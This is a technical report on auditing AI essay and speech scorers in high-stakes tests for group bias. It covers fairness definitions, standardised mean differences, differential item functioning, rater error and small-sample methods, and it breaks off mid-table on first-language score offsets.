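# Bias audits of AI in high-stakes tests: detection, remedy and when to document again

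## Where is AI used in high-stakes tests, and who is responsible for it?

A high-stakes assessment is a test whose result helps decide something important for the person who takes it, such as admission to a university, a professional licence, a visa or a job. Many testing organisations now use AI components, which are parts of a test run by trained models. These components score essays and recorded speech, draft questions, compare a candidate's face with an identity document and check for cheating.

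In testing, the construct is the knowledge or skill that a test sets out to measure. Bias is a systematic difference in scores or treatment between groups that does not come from the construct. For example, an essay scorer is biased if it gives speakers of one first language lower marks than other candidates who write equally well. A bias audit is a planned check of an AI component for such differences, with stated groups, measures and thresholds. The auditor can be the component's owner or an outsider, and needs to know which parts of the test run on AI, how those parts work and which organisation controls them.

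### AI from question writing to score report

*Artificial Intelligence in Large-Scale Assessment Programs* (Lorié and Dadey, 2026) describes six stages of US state school testing: defining the construct, writing the content, trying it out, administering the test, scoring it and reporting the results. AI use varies widely across these stages. Machines have scored written answers for at least two decades, but Lorié and Dadey knew of no large programme that uses AI to help define what a test measures.

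Question writing is expensive, which explains much of the interest in automating it. Writing and reviewing a single question for the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the US government's survey of school achievement, costs $3,700 on average. Adaptive tests need very large stocks of questions because they choose each one according to the candidate's earlier answers. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (Bulut, Beiting-Parrish and colleagues, 2024) gives as examples the GRE, for admission to graduate school, and the NCLEX, the US licensing examination for nurses. Older question generators filled in templates that subject experts had designed, but language models can draft a whole passage along with its questions.

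The Duolingo English Test is the best-documented case. It is an online test that takes about an hour and is accepted by more than 5,900 academic programmes, according to Naismith, Cardwell and colleagues (2025), in *Duolingo English Test Technical Manual*. Generative AI drafts its material and people review the drafts. In one study that Lorié and Dadey cite, reviewers kept 454 of 789 reading passages with their questions (58%), and in a later one 725 of 900 listening tasks (81%). The difference does not show a trend, because the studies used different tasks and different methods of generation. The test also has a two-stage writing task in which a candidate's first answer determines the AI-written follow-up prompt, so two candidates may get different prompts.

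AI can also help review questions, but the published error rates are high for a secure examination. In one experiment, a small open model classified 18% of the bad reading questions as good. In another, several models working together missed 17% of the medical licensing questions that clinicians had judged flawed. Both experiments date from 2024 and stronger models now exist, but a programme would need new evidence from its own questions before dropping human review.

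Questions that pass review usually go to a field test, in which real candidates answer them before they count towards scores. The answers show how hard each question is and whether it is harder for one group than for another of equal ability (differential item functioning). Researchers have tried to predict both from a question's wording or from answers generated by language models. In one study, model-generated answers improved the estimates from a small human sample, but the results did not match those from a full sample. For now, these methods help a programme decide which questions to field-test, but they do not replace testing with real candidates.

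On test day, AI is mostly used for security. Candidates can take the TOEFL iBT, an English test that many universities use for admission, at a test centre or at home. The *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* (Manna, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes software that monitors activity and settings on the candidate's computer and alerts human proctors to unusual behaviour or room conditions. Duolingo checks recordings after the session. Software flags events, and human reviewers examine them before deciding whether to certify the result.

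AI affects candidates most directly through scoring. ETS, which owns TOEFL, launched a redesigned version of the test in January 2026. *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* states that ETS's AI engine will score the speaking and writing responses, and that human rating remains a critical part of the process. ETS (2024) described how it builds such an engine. People score a set of responses, engineers train a model to reproduce those scores, and staff then run a pilot and review the results for bias. Duolingo's scores also come from automated models, and Duolingo reviews them as part of certification.

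The last stage, the score report, has changed least. US state programmes still send fixed templates in which little varies except the name, scores and achievement level. Lorié and Dadey discuss reports that a language model would write for each student, but mainly as a proposal.

### Three kinds of scorer

Essay scorers with the same purpose can work quite differently. This matters to an auditor because the way a scorer works determines how it goes wrong and what makes it change.

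A **feature-based scorer** works from measurements that its developers chose. Software calculates properties of the essay, for instance errors per hundred words, range of vocabulary and sentence length. A statistical model then combines them. In the simplest form,

predicted score = w₀ + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

where each f is a feature and each w is a weight. Developers find the weights by fitting the formula to essays that human raters have already scored. An auditor can therefore go through the features one at a time and see which of them lowers a group's scores. The usual weakness is that a feature is only a rough stand-in for quality. Long essays tend to be better essays, for example, so a formula may reward padding. The scorer changes when its developer refits the weights or alters the way the software measures a feature.

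A **fine-tuned language model** has no such list. The developer takes a general model already trained on a lot of text and trains it further on human-scored answers, often separately for each question. This training adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, until its output comes close to the human scores. The model normally outputs a probability for each point on the scale, and the system derives a score from these probabilities. Cambium, which supplies automated scoring for US state tests, has used language models this way since 2020.

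Fine-tuned models agree well with human raters overall. The usual measure, quadratic weighted kappa, corrects for chance agreement, penalises large disagreements more than small ones and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Across eight public essay tasks, Lorié and Dadey report about 0.78 for one set of fine-tuned models and 0.83 for a system that combined language models with traditional features. Two human raters typically reach 0.7 to 0.8. But an overall figure can hide a large error for a small group. Fine-tuning can also build a tendency of the original raters, such as harshness towards a particular dialect, into the model's parameters, where nobody can read it directly. If the developer keeps its own copy of the model, the scorer stays the same until the developer retrains or replaces it.

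With a **prompted language model**, the developer writes instructions, adds the scoring guide and perhaps a few scored examples, and sends these with the candidate's essay to a general-purpose model, which returns a score as text. Because the developer does no training, it doesn't need to collect thousands of human-scored essays, but it still needs some to check how good the scores are. Changing the wording or the examples can shift the results, and so can a new version of the underlying model, even if the developer has changed nothing.

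A 2024 study found that models such as GPT-4 did not perform consistently enough across tasks for testing programmes to rely on prompting alone. Those models are several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. But prompted scorers still change, even with better models.

Language models can also give different answers to the same input, so testing programmes fix the settings to give identical essays identical scores. Auditors need this repeatability, but a repeatable scorer can make the same biased error every time. In practice, systems also mix the three designs. Many average the scores from a feature-based model with those from fine-tuned models. IELTS (2026), which compares its own test with the rival TOEFL, lists the named features that ETS's scorer uses alongside the guide for human raters.

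### The chain of responsibility

Up to four parties stand between a trained model and a decision about a candidate.

The model supplier trains the general-purpose language model. Few organisations can afford to do this, so most scorers and question generators that use language models rely on another organisation's model. Some suppliers publish the parameters, and anyone who downloads them has a copy that will not change. Others keep the model on their own servers, and customers use it over the internet.

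The developer turns a model into an AI component. It picks the training essays or writes the prompt, tests the result and decides when to update it. The deploying organisation, which is usually the testing organisation but may be the employer in recruitment, uses the component on candidates. It decides whether a person rates the essay as well as the machine, and what happens after a security alert. EU law uses the terms "provider" and "deployer", which it defines in its own way. Lorié and Dadey argue that the threat to valid scores grows as people depend more on the AI system. A question writer can reject a poor draft and write another, but an official who receives thousands of finished scores has little to compare them with.

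The last party is the score user, which is the university, employer or licensing board that relies on the result. A score user can raise its minimum score or stop accepting the test, but it cannot fix the AI scorer and may know little about it. Sabancı University's *2026 TOEFL iBT*, a guide for applicants to the redesigned test, says that human raters and an AI engine both evaluate speaking and writing. ETS's statement for teachers says that the engine does the scoring and that human rating is critical to the process. An admissions officer cannot tell from these two statements whether a person scored a particular essay.

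One organisation may fill several of these roles. ETS, for example, develops its own scoring engine and uses it to score its own candidates. In US state school testing, more organisations share the work. A state agency and its vendors design the test together, and the vendors do most of the technical work. AI is introduced through either the original call for bids or a change request to an existing contract. An agency that does not ask about AI at either point has little opportunity to ask later.

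### The professional standards

Written rules for dividing up these duties existed in testing long before language models. The main ones are in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (the *Standards*), which three US associations publish jointly: AERA (the American Educational Research Association), NCME (the National Council on Measurement in Education) and APA (the American Psychological Association). Their *History of the Standards* lists joint editions from 1966, 1974, 1985 and 1999, and the current edition dates from 2014. It covers validity, reliability, fairness, scoring, documentation and the duties of the people who make and use tests.

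The *Standards* bind in practice, though they are not law, because nearly everyone who might challenge a test measures it against them. NCME's *Testing Standards* records that each association's governing body formally approved the text as best practice for its members. Melconian (2026), in *AI and the Future of Testing Standards*, adds that licensing and certification bodies have to answer to the *Standards* in lawsuits and accreditation reviews. Melconian runs a company that sells AI systems to such bodies and so has a reason to stress this, but test owners' conduct is consistent with it. Manna and colleagues state that the TOEFL manual follows the 2014 edition, and Naismith and colleagues report that outside evaluators compared Duolingo's processes and documentation with the same edition. These statements show that the owners expect critics to use the *Standards*, though they don't prove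 that the tests are fair.

For automated scoring, as Melconian summarises the 2014 text, a test owner should evaluate validity for the relevant subgroups and review the algorithm for potential bias. Before the scorer goes into use, the owner should also document what responses look like at each score level and the theory and data behind the scoring model. This is fairly straightforward for a developer working with a list of weighted features, but much harder for a vendor that rents a model whose training data it has never seen. According to NCME, part of this difficulty was already a major issue in the 2014 revision, eight years before ChatGPT appeared. Owners want to keep their algorithms secret, but test users need to evaluate them.

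The *Standards* are being revised by 16 people whom the associations chose from nearly 200 nominations (AERA, *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024). NCME's annual meeting programme, *Moving Measurement Forward* (2026), lists three sessions on the revision for 10 and 11 April 2026. In one, AERA and NCME planned to present major changes to the chapters on test development, administration, scoring and documentation, and to ask members for their reactions. Another, also run by AERA and NCME, covered proposed changes for workplace, licensing and educational tests. In July 2026 Melconian still described the revision as in progress. Until it is finished, test owners have to apply the 2014 wording to systems that its drafters had not seen.

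### A worked example

The rest of this report uses an invented case as its running example. A testing organisation offers an English test for university admission, and every candidate writes one essay. The organisation licenses an essay scorer from a vendor. Rather than train its own model, the vendor sends each essay, with a scoring guide and a few scored examples, to a language model that a third company runs on its own servers. The score comes back through the vendor within seconds. Human raters also score one essay in ten. Universities see only the final result and compare it with their minimum.

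| Party in the invented case | Role | What it controls or knows | What it does not have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model company | Model supplier | The model, its training and the dates of its updates | Candidates' identities, human scores |
| Vendor | Developer | The prompt, the examples and its own test results | Candidates' first languages, sex or disabilities |
| Testing organisation | Deploying organisation | Candidates' background data, human scores and the use of the machine score | The prompt, details of the model |
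| University | Score user | Its minimum score and how admitted students later perform | The essays, any information about the scorer |

Suppose the language model vendor releases an update, and speakers of one first language begin to receive slightly lower scores. The testing organisation has the data needed to detect the drop, but it may not know that the model changed. The vendor could test the new version against the old one, but it cannot sort the essays by first language unless the testing organisation shares that information.

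## When is a difference between groups a bias, and how is it measured?

Suppose the testing organisation in the invented case compares average essay scores by first language and finds that speakers of one language (group A) score lower than everyone else. This gap alone doesn't show that the scorer is biased. Group A may have had fewer years of English at school, in which case an accurate scorer should give its members lower marks on average. To check for bias, the organisation has to compare candidates of equal proficiency, but nobody can observe proficiency directly.

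### Three definitions of fairness

Johnson (2025), in *Responsible AI for Measurement and Learning*, describes three definitions of fairness that cover much of the machine-learning literature on the subject. They relate a candidate's machine score (S), true proficiency (T) and group (G). The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and a vertical bar means "among people with the same".

- Independence, S ⊥ G: every group has the same distribution of scores.
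- Separation, S ⊥ G | T: among people of the same proficiency, every group has the same distribution of scores.
- Sufficiency, T ⊥ G | S: among people with the same score, every group has the same distribution of proficiency.

These definitions conflict when groups differ in proficiency and the scorer makes mistakes. Suppose 40 of 100 candidates in group A write well enough for university, and 60 of 100 in group B do. In both groups the scorer passes 90% of the good writers and 10% of the others, so separation holds. But 42 candidates pass in group A and 58 in group B, which violates independence. Sufficiency fails too, because 86% of the group A candidates who pass are good writers, compared with 93% in group B.

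Measurement specialists mostly reject independence for test scores. Johnson and McCaffrey (2023), in *Evaluating Fairness of Automated Scoring in Educational Measurement*, argue that if groups really differ in writing ability, forcing their scores to match is unfair to the group that writes better. They consider both separation and sufficiency reasonable.

Sufficiency appeals to admissions officers because they want a given score to mean the same thing whoever earned it, but a scorer can achieve it by using group membership. If group A writes less well on average, a scorer that uses candidates' first language can make better predictions by slightly lowering every group A score. Two candidates from different groups could then submit the same essay and get different marks. Separation rules this out, which is a good reason to prefer it in an examination. It is also the principle behind differential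 item functioning, which testing organisations have used for decades. *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine-Learning Measurement Bias* applies the same idea to psychological tests, defining a model as biased if it predicts different scores for groups with the same true level of the trait.

### Comparing the machine with human raters

Since T is out of reach, most checks of a scorer use human ratings (H) in its place. The most common one is the standardised mean difference (SMD) for each group g:

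SMD = (mean S in group g − mean H in group g) / s

Here s is a standard deviation, usually one that pools the group's human and machine scores. A negative SMD means the machine gives the group lower scores than people do. Williamson, Xi and Breyer proposed in 2012 that an absolute value above 0.10 should prompt a closer look, and this threshold is still used. Johnson and McCaffrey note that the SMD was the only fairness check required in a recent competition to score NAEP answers automatically. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2025) reports that it is also the usual check for group differences when generative AI does the scoring.

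The SMD compares averages across a whole group, so it doesn't test separation. Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019), in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, proposed three measures that assess different problems separately. Each uses a regression to calculate the share of the variation in scoring error that group membership explains (R²). The ideal value is zero, and there is no agreed threshold.

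| Measure | Quantity to explain | Explained by | What a large value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score accuracy | (S − H)² | G | The scorer makes bigger errors for some groups |
| Overall score difference | S − H | G | The scorer is higher or lower than human raters for some groups |
| Conditional score difference | S − H | G, after allowing for H | Groups get different machine scores at the same human score |

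Only the conditional score difference approximates separation. The distinction also matters for language models. Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, compared language models with a traditional scorer and found that both departed from human scores for English learners. The traditional scorer had larger overall gaps, while the language models had subtler disparities that an auditor could miss by looking only at overall gaps.

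### Test questions and pass rates

Differential item functioning (DIF) applies separation to a single question. If X = 1 stands for a correct answer, a question is free of DIF when

P(X = 1 | T, G) = P(X = 1 | T)

A test question shows no differential item functioning (DIF) if people of equal ability have the same chance of answering it correctly, whichever group they belong to. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure is a common way to check this. The analyst sorts candidates into bands by total test score and compares the groups' odds of a correct answer within each band. Suppose that in one band 60 of 100 group B candidates answer correctly and 45 of 100 in group A do. The odds ratio is (60 × 55) / (40 × 45) = 1.83, where 1 would mean no difference. The procedure combines the bands into one ratio, α. ETS converts α to its own scale, −2.35 × ln(α), and treats DIF as large if the result's absolute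 value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. A combined ratio of 1.83 gives −1.42, just short of the 1.5 needed.

The method uses the total score as a stand-in for ability. If most of the questions disadvantage group A, the total does too, and the analyst compares people of different ability as if they were equally able.

The impact ratio concerns the result of the test and ignores proficiency:

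impact ratio = pass rate of group g / pass rate of the group with the highest rate

Under the four-fifths rule in the US *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* of 1978, an impact ratio below 0.80 counts as evidence of adverse impact. New York City's audit law for automated hiring tools uses the same ratio. The ratio measures independence, so a low value is a reason to investigate but doesn't establish bias in the sense used here. It also depends heavily on how hard the test is. With pass rates of 90% and 96%, the ratio is 0.94, well above the threshold, even though one group fails two and a half times as often as the other.

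### Why one flag can appear without the other

Suppose human raters give group A's essays an average of 3.00 and the machine gives them 2.88, and both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 0.8. Then

SMD = (2.88 − 3.00) / 0.8 = −0.15

which is beyond the 0.10 limit. Suppose also that 48% of group A pass, compared with 64% of group B, the group with the highest rate. The impact ratio is 0.48 / 0.64 = 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule.

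If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the pass rates imply that the group averages are about 0.41 standard deviations apart. If the machine's scores also match those of human raters for group B, its under-scoring of group A explains only part of that gap, 0.15 standard deviations. Correcting the under-scoring would raise group A's pass rate to about 54% and the impact ratio to 0.84. The test would then satisfy the four-fifths rule, although nearly two-thirds of the gap between the averages would remain.

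The SMD can also detect a difference that the impact ratio misses. Suppose two equally proficient groups would each have a 90% pass rate on human scores. If the machine marks group A down by the same 0.15 standard deviations, that group's pass rate falls to 87%, so about three in every hundred group A candidates fail because of the scorer. The impact ratio is still 0.97, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

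If the machine reproduces human scores exactly but a smaller share of group A passes than of the comparison group, the SMD is zero however low the impact ratio falls. Group A may be less proficient, or the human raters may be biased against it and the machine may have copied their bias. Neither measure distinguishes between these explanations.

### A scorer that knew nothing about language

Loukina and colleagues, who worked at ETS, showed that the SMD can flag an unbiased scorer. They used 26,710 recorded answers from 4,452 people who took a test of spoken English. The group included 742 native speakers of each of six languages. Human raters had scored each answer from 1 to 4. The researchers fitted four artificial scorers on three-quarters of the data and tested them on the rest.

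The random scorer used only random numbers. The perfect scorer used the human score with a little random noise added, and its output correlated with human scores at 0.97. The near-perfect scorer had more noise and a correlation of 0.83. None of these three scorers had any information about a candidate's language. The metadata scorer used only the candidate's home country and the country where they took the test, not the answer. Its correlation was 0.44.

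| First language | Mean human score | SMD, random | SMD, perfect | SMD, near-perfect | SMD, metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 2.74 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Chinese | 2.60 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.40 |
| German | 3.35 | −0.78 | −0.02 | −0.13 | 0.93 |
| Japanese | 2.29 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.70 |
| Korean | 2.63 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Spanish | 2.92 | −0.20 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.27 |

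The near-perfect scorer crosses the 0.10 limit for German and Japanese speakers, although it treats every language alike. The cause is that a regression with imperfect information makes cautious predictions. It pulls high scores down towards the overall average and low scores up. German speakers had many high scores, so as a group they lost, and Japanese speakers gained. For a scorer of this kind the size of the effect is easy to work out:

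expected SMD = (r − 1) × z

where r is the scorer's correlation with human scores and z is how far the group's human average lies from the overall average, in standard deviations. German speakers were 0.78 above it, so the formula gives (0.83 − 1) × 0.78 = −0.13. Japanese speakers were 0.63 below it, which gives +0.11.

To confirm the explanation, Loukina and colleagues drew 450 answers from each language so that all six groups had the same mix of human scores. The SMDs fell below 0.02 for all three scorers that were blind to language but stayed high for the metadata scorer.

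The other measures gave conflicting results about which scorer was fair. On the original data, language explained 5.8% of the near-perfect scorer's overall score difference and 0.2% of the metadata scorer's. By that measure, the metadata scorer was the fairest of the four, even though it scored people purely by geography. It gave each group roughly its correct average, which left almost no overall difference for language to explain. The conditional score difference revealed the bias, since language explained 20.7% of it for the metadata scorer and had no significant effect for the other three.

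An SMD can also depend heavily on the exact formula. The metadata scorer's SMD for German speakers was 0.93, even though its average score for each group was close to the human average. Loukina and colleagues had standardised human and machine scores separately before subtracting. The metadata scorer's scores varied little, so dividing by their small standard deviation magnified the differences between groups. Johnson and McCaffrey treat this version as a separate measure, the difference in standardised means. An SMD is therefore hard to interpret unless the audit gives the formula.

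The flag for German speakers is still useful to the testing organisation. Under the near-perfect scorer, German speakers' average would drop from 3.35 to 3.16, which matters if a university compares this year's scores with last year's. But Loukina and colleagues point out that developers would waste their time looking for a problem specific to German accents. They would need to make the scorer more accurate at the top and bottom of the scale.

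### The same measures on a real speech scorer

Loukina and colleagues then tested a real feature-based scorer on the same recordings. It used 77 features measuring pronunciation, fluency, grammar and vocabulary, but none measuring content. They also built two variants. One used a separate model for each first language. The other kept only the 34 features in which first language explained no more than 3% of the variation among answers with the same human score.

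| Version | Correlation with human scores | Overall score difference | Conditional score difference | SMD, German | SMD, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 features | 0.71 | 1.7% | 6.2% | 0.08 | −0.26 |
| One model per language | 0.72 | not significant | 13.5% | 0.35 | −0.24 |
| 34 features | 0.67 | 4.5% | 3.0% | −0.07 | −0.18 |

Each variant improved one measure and made the other worse. Training a separate model for each language removed the overall difference, because each model centred its predictions on its own group's average, but it more than doubled the conditional difference. Dropping features halved the conditional difference but reduced accuracy and increased the overall difference.

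For German speakers, the direction of the 77-feature scorer's error depended on the measure. Relative to human scores, their machine scores were 0.11 points lower overall than those of Spanish speakers, on a four-point scale. Among people with the same human score, German speakers' machine scores were 0.16 points higher. Japanese speakers showed no significant overall difference from Spanish speakers, but at the same human score their machine scores were 0.33 points lower.

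Loukina and colleagues say that none of these measures is more important in principle, but that a scorer with a substantial conditional difference would be unacceptable in a high-stakes international test. Conditional difference should also take priority in the invented English test, because universities compare candidates from every country against the same minimum score.

### When the human scores are wrong

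All of these comparisons use the human score as the true score. Loukina and colleagues say they did this for simplicity. Human scores can be wrong in two ways, which need different remedies.

One problem with human scores is random error. Two raters often disagree about the same answer, and in Loukina's data their scores correlated at only 0.66. Johnson and McCaffrey object that such error can make a fair scorer look biased in the conditional score difference. Suppose a German speaker and a Japanese speaker both get a 3 from a human rater. German speakers did much better on average, so the German speaker is more likely to have deserved more than a 3 and met a harsh rater, and the Japanese speaker is more likely to have deserved less and met a generous one. A machine that judged both answers correctly would therefore tend to give the German speaker the higher score.

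The size of this effect is roughly

apparent gap = b × (1 − ρ) × (difference between the groups' average human scores)

where ρ is the reliability of a single human score within a group and b is the rise in the machine score for each point of true score. The published averages and correlations imply values of about 0.58 for ρ and 0.76 for b, if raters are equally consistent with every group. A perfectly fair scorer would then appear to favour German over Spanish speakers by about 0.14 points, and to mark Japanese speakers down by about 0.20. The reported gaps were 0.16 and 0.33. So rater error could explain nearly all of the German result and more than half of the Japanese one. This is only a rough calculation, but it suggests that the real scorer was biased against Japanese speakers and perhaps against nobody else.

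Johnson and McCaffrey's solution is to estimate each answer's true score, meaning the average it would get from all possible raters. This requires a sample of answers that two people have scored independently, because their disagreement shows how large the random error is. One of their methods, errors-in-variables regression, fits

S = β₀ + β₁T + β_g + error

where β_g is the extra amount that group g gets at the same true score. The analyst puts human scores in place of T and corrects the calculation for their unreliability. If separation holds, β_g is zero for every group. Their other method, a structural equation model, also checks whether the machine score rises with true score at the same rate in each group, and whether it is equally scattered. Johnson, Liu and McCaffrey (2022), in *Psychometric Methods to Evaluate Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in Automated Scoring*, had earlier corrected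 for rater error in another way, by combining the human and machine scores into a single statistic that stands in for the true score.

Johnson and McCaffrey tried their two methods on more than 16,000 pupils' answers to each of three reading questions, using a deliberately simple scorer that counted pairs of letters. For the first two questions, the largest gaps between ethnic groups at the same true score were under 0.1 standard deviations. Most of the statistical tests were still significant, because with so many answers even a trivial difference is. The third question had a real problem, because the machine favoured Asian pupils over American Indian and Alaska Native pupils by 0.22 points on a four-point scale, or 0.32 standard deviations, compared with human scoring. Asian pupils had more often repeated words from the question, and the scorer gave higher scores for this. Johnson and McCaffrey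 give no general threshold for these methods, but recommend setting one for each test according to the stakes and whether a person also scores the answer.

The other kind of error is systematic. If most raters are harsh towards a dialect, the bias carries into their average and the estimated true score, so none of the methods above can detect it. WestEd's *Machines Imitating Humans* makes the same point about comparing machine and human scores in general.

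Testing organisations check their raters by mixing in answers that several experts have already scored, and they retrain or remove raters who deviate. This catches individuals, but not a prejudice that the experts share. Evidence from outside the essay is more useful for detecting a shared prejudice. Casabianca and colleagues recommend testing human scores for DIF before machine scores. In the invented case, the testing organisation could compare candidates who did equally well on the reading and listening sections, and see whether human raters give group A lower essay scores. A gap would be a reason to have other experts rescore the essays without knowing who wrote them, but it would not prove bias, because people can read better than they write.

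### When a group is too small

The invented testing organisation has human scores for one essay in ten. If 500 speakers of a language take the test, it has only 50 essays from which to calculate the standardised mean difference (SMD) between their human and machine scores. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.75 and equal spreads, the standard error of the SMD is about 0.71/√n, which is 0.10 for 50 essays. About a third of such groups would cross the 0.10 limit by chance, even if the scorer were unbiased. An audit of ten groups this size would almost certainly flag at least one. Estimating the SMD to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes roughly 770 human-scored essays per group.

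An organisation can leave small groups out of its analysis, but Casabianca and colleagues warn that those groups may then go unassessed. It is better to at least publish the uncertainty, and *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) recommends reporting a separate confidence interval for every group. A common way to calculate these intervals is the bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the data, but *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) cautions that it is unreliable for extremely small samples.

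*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses standard tests for pass rates in large groups and Bayesian intervals for those in small ones. A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible pass rates and updates it with the results. If 4 of 10 candidates pass and every rate was equally plausible beforehand, the true rate has a 95% chance of lying between about 17% and 69%. That interval is so wide that an impact ratio based on those ten people is nearly useless.

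Empirical Bayes methods go further by using the other groups as evidence. They estimate how much SMDs really vary across groups, then pull each group's result towards the average:

adjusted SMD = w × (group's SMD) + (1 − w) × (average SMD)

w = τ² / (τ² + se²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true SMDs across groups and se is the standard error of this group's SMD. Suppose τ is 0.05, the average SMD is zero and a group with 50 essays has an SMD of −0.20. Its standard error is 0.10, so w is 0.2 and the adjusted SMD is −0.04. With 800 essays, the same SMD has a standard error of 0.025, so w is 0.8 and the adjusted SMD is −0.16.

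Zwick, Thayer and Lewis (2000), in *Using Loss Functions for DIF Detection*, used this approach to decide which test questions to flag, and *An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring* (2025) extended it to machine scores. The approach is risky because it assumes that small groups resemble the rest. If a machine scored candidates with a rare speech impairment differently from everyone else, the adjustment would shrink the result that should cause alarm.

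Both works partly answer the objection by adding a loss function, a measure of how bad each kind of mistake would be. In the example, the group of 50 still has about a 9% chance of a true SMD beyond −0.10. If the organisation considers a missed bias 20 times as bad as a false alarm, it should flag any group with more than a 1 in 21 (about 5%) chance of a true SMD that large. It should therefore flag this group, even though the group's adjusted SMD is −0.04. The sensible and inexpensive next step is to have people score more of the group's essays.

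## How is an AI scoring model tested for bias before it is used?

Before any candidate's result depends on an AI essay scorer, an organisation can test it on essays that people have already scored. Preparing the test takes more effort than running it, because the choice of groups, essays and human raters determines which biases the organisation can find. ETS researchers and Duolingo have each published accounts of most of the steps.

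### Preparing the essays

The organisation first describes who will take the test and lists the groups it will compare. *Responsible AI for Test Equity and Quality* (Burstein, LaFlair and colleagues, 2024) explains how Duolingo does this for a five-minute writing task. Duolingo selects answers from roughly equal numbers of men and women with seven first languages: Arabic, Bengali, English, Gujarati, Mandarin Chinese, Spanish and Telugu. It chose these languages because they are the most common among its candidates and come from many language families. The list omits Japanese, Korean and German, although the TOEFL study discussed below found its largest differences between speakers of those three languages.

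A random sample contains too few essays from small groups. If 1% of candidates speak a language, 10,000 random essays will include about 100 of theirs, but estimating an SMD to within 0.05 takes about 770. To compare ten languages this precisely, the organisation in the invented case would need about 7,700 essays, 770 from each language. It would then have to weight the languages by their real shares of candidates when calculating overall accuracy. Casabianca and colleagues also suggest oversampling small groups in the essays used to train a scorer, because groups may write differently and the scorer has to learn to score each style.

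Two people should score each essay independently, so the analyst can separate rater error from bias. Casabianca and colleagues recommend checking whether pairs of raters agree as often on each group's answers as overall. If they agree less often on one group, the human scores are a less reliable standard for testing the model on that group. Duolingo's raters mark content, coherence, vocabulary and grammar on a six-point scale, and Duolingo monitors how well they agree.

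The developer has to keep the test essays out of everything that shapes the scorer, including the training data, the choice of features and the wording of any prompt. If one candidate wrote two essays, both should go in the training set or both in the test set. Ideally, the test essays also answer different questions from the training essays, because new questions will appear in real use. This separation is hard to guarantee with another company's language model, because that company may have trained it on published essays. An organisation's own unpublished essays therefore make a better test.

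The organisation should also set its thresholds before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a team that compares ten groups on several measures can pick the measure on which its scorer looks best. Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, summarise the limits that Williamson, Xi and Breyer proposed in 2012. The quadratic weighted kappa between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70, and no more than 0.10 below the kappa between two human raters. The SMD should stay within 0.15 overall and within 0.10 for individual groups. None of these limits applies to differences at equal proficiency, so the organisation has to set its own limit for those.

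### Comparing groups and deciding

The analyst calculates each group's standardized mean difference (SMD) and then compares test takers of equal proficiency from different groups. For this comparison, Duolingo uses differential rater functioning, a method for finding human raters who are harsh on particular groups. Duolingo treats the AI model as another rater and estimates how much its scores for answers of the same quality differ by sex or first language.

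Duolingo repeats this analysis for individual features, such as the rate of grammatical errors or the share of advanced words. If the software counted Gujarati names as spelling mistakes, Gujarati speakers would have higher error rates than other candidates who write equally well, and the analyst could trace the problem to that feature. Duolingo can also calculate how much each feature contributes to a score, which would show how many points candidates lost because of the false errors.

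For language models, Casabianca and colleagues suggest highlighting the words that most influenced a score and asking experts whether those words should matter. They warn that these explanations aren't always useful and also need to be checked. The table below draws on their recommendations.

| Check | Feature-based scorer | Fine-tuned language model | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare machine and human scores by group | Yes | Yes | Yes, after collecting human scores |
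| Check the human scores used to build the scorer | Yes | Yes | Only if the prompt includes scored examples |
| Compare features by group | Yes | No | No |
| Highlight influential words | Rarely needed | Yes | Only with access to the model's internals |
| Score the same essays again later | After an update | After an update | At regular intervals |

An analyst can also edit an essay's style without changing its argument and see whether the score changes. A vendor can do this without any background data on the candidates.

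In the last step, Duolingo puts its evidence on a new scoring model into an "exam change proposal", which several experts must approve before the model goes into use. Burstein and colleagues, most of whom work for Duolingo, don't publish the results or the thresholds a model must meet, so outsiders can't tell how large a difference would stop a launch.

The organisation can also approve a scorer with restrictions. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012), cited in Gui's *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), compared machine and human scores in two high-stakes programmes. The scores were similar for most groups defined by sex, ethnicity and country, but the exceptions led to policies that limited the machine's influence on reported scores.

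### First-language differences on TOEFL essays

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) tested a scorer built on Gemma 3, a Google model that anyone can download. Gayed fine-tuned the 27-billion-parameter version on 480 TOEFL essays that answered two questions. The test set contained 12,100 other TOEFL essays from 2006 and 2007, with 1,100 for each of 11 first languages. These essays answered eight questions that were not in the fine-tuning data.

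The public data give the human scores only as low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4 to 5), so Gayed sorted the machine scores into the same bands. The scorer chose the same band as the human raters for 78% of essays and was off by two bands on only two essays. Its weighted kappa was 0.702, just above the 0.70 threshold, and varied little between questions. Agreement looked similar across languages, ranging from 75.6% for Italian speakers to 79.8% for Turkish speakers.

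Within the bands, however, the scores differed by language. Gayed calculated how far each language's machine scores were from the average for all essays in the same human band, in standard deviations of the machine scores within a band.

| First language | Offset | Essays that human raters put in the high band | Essays in the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | +0.55 | 61% | 26 |
| French | +0.32 | 42% | 23 |
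| Hindi | +0.29 | 58% | 13 |
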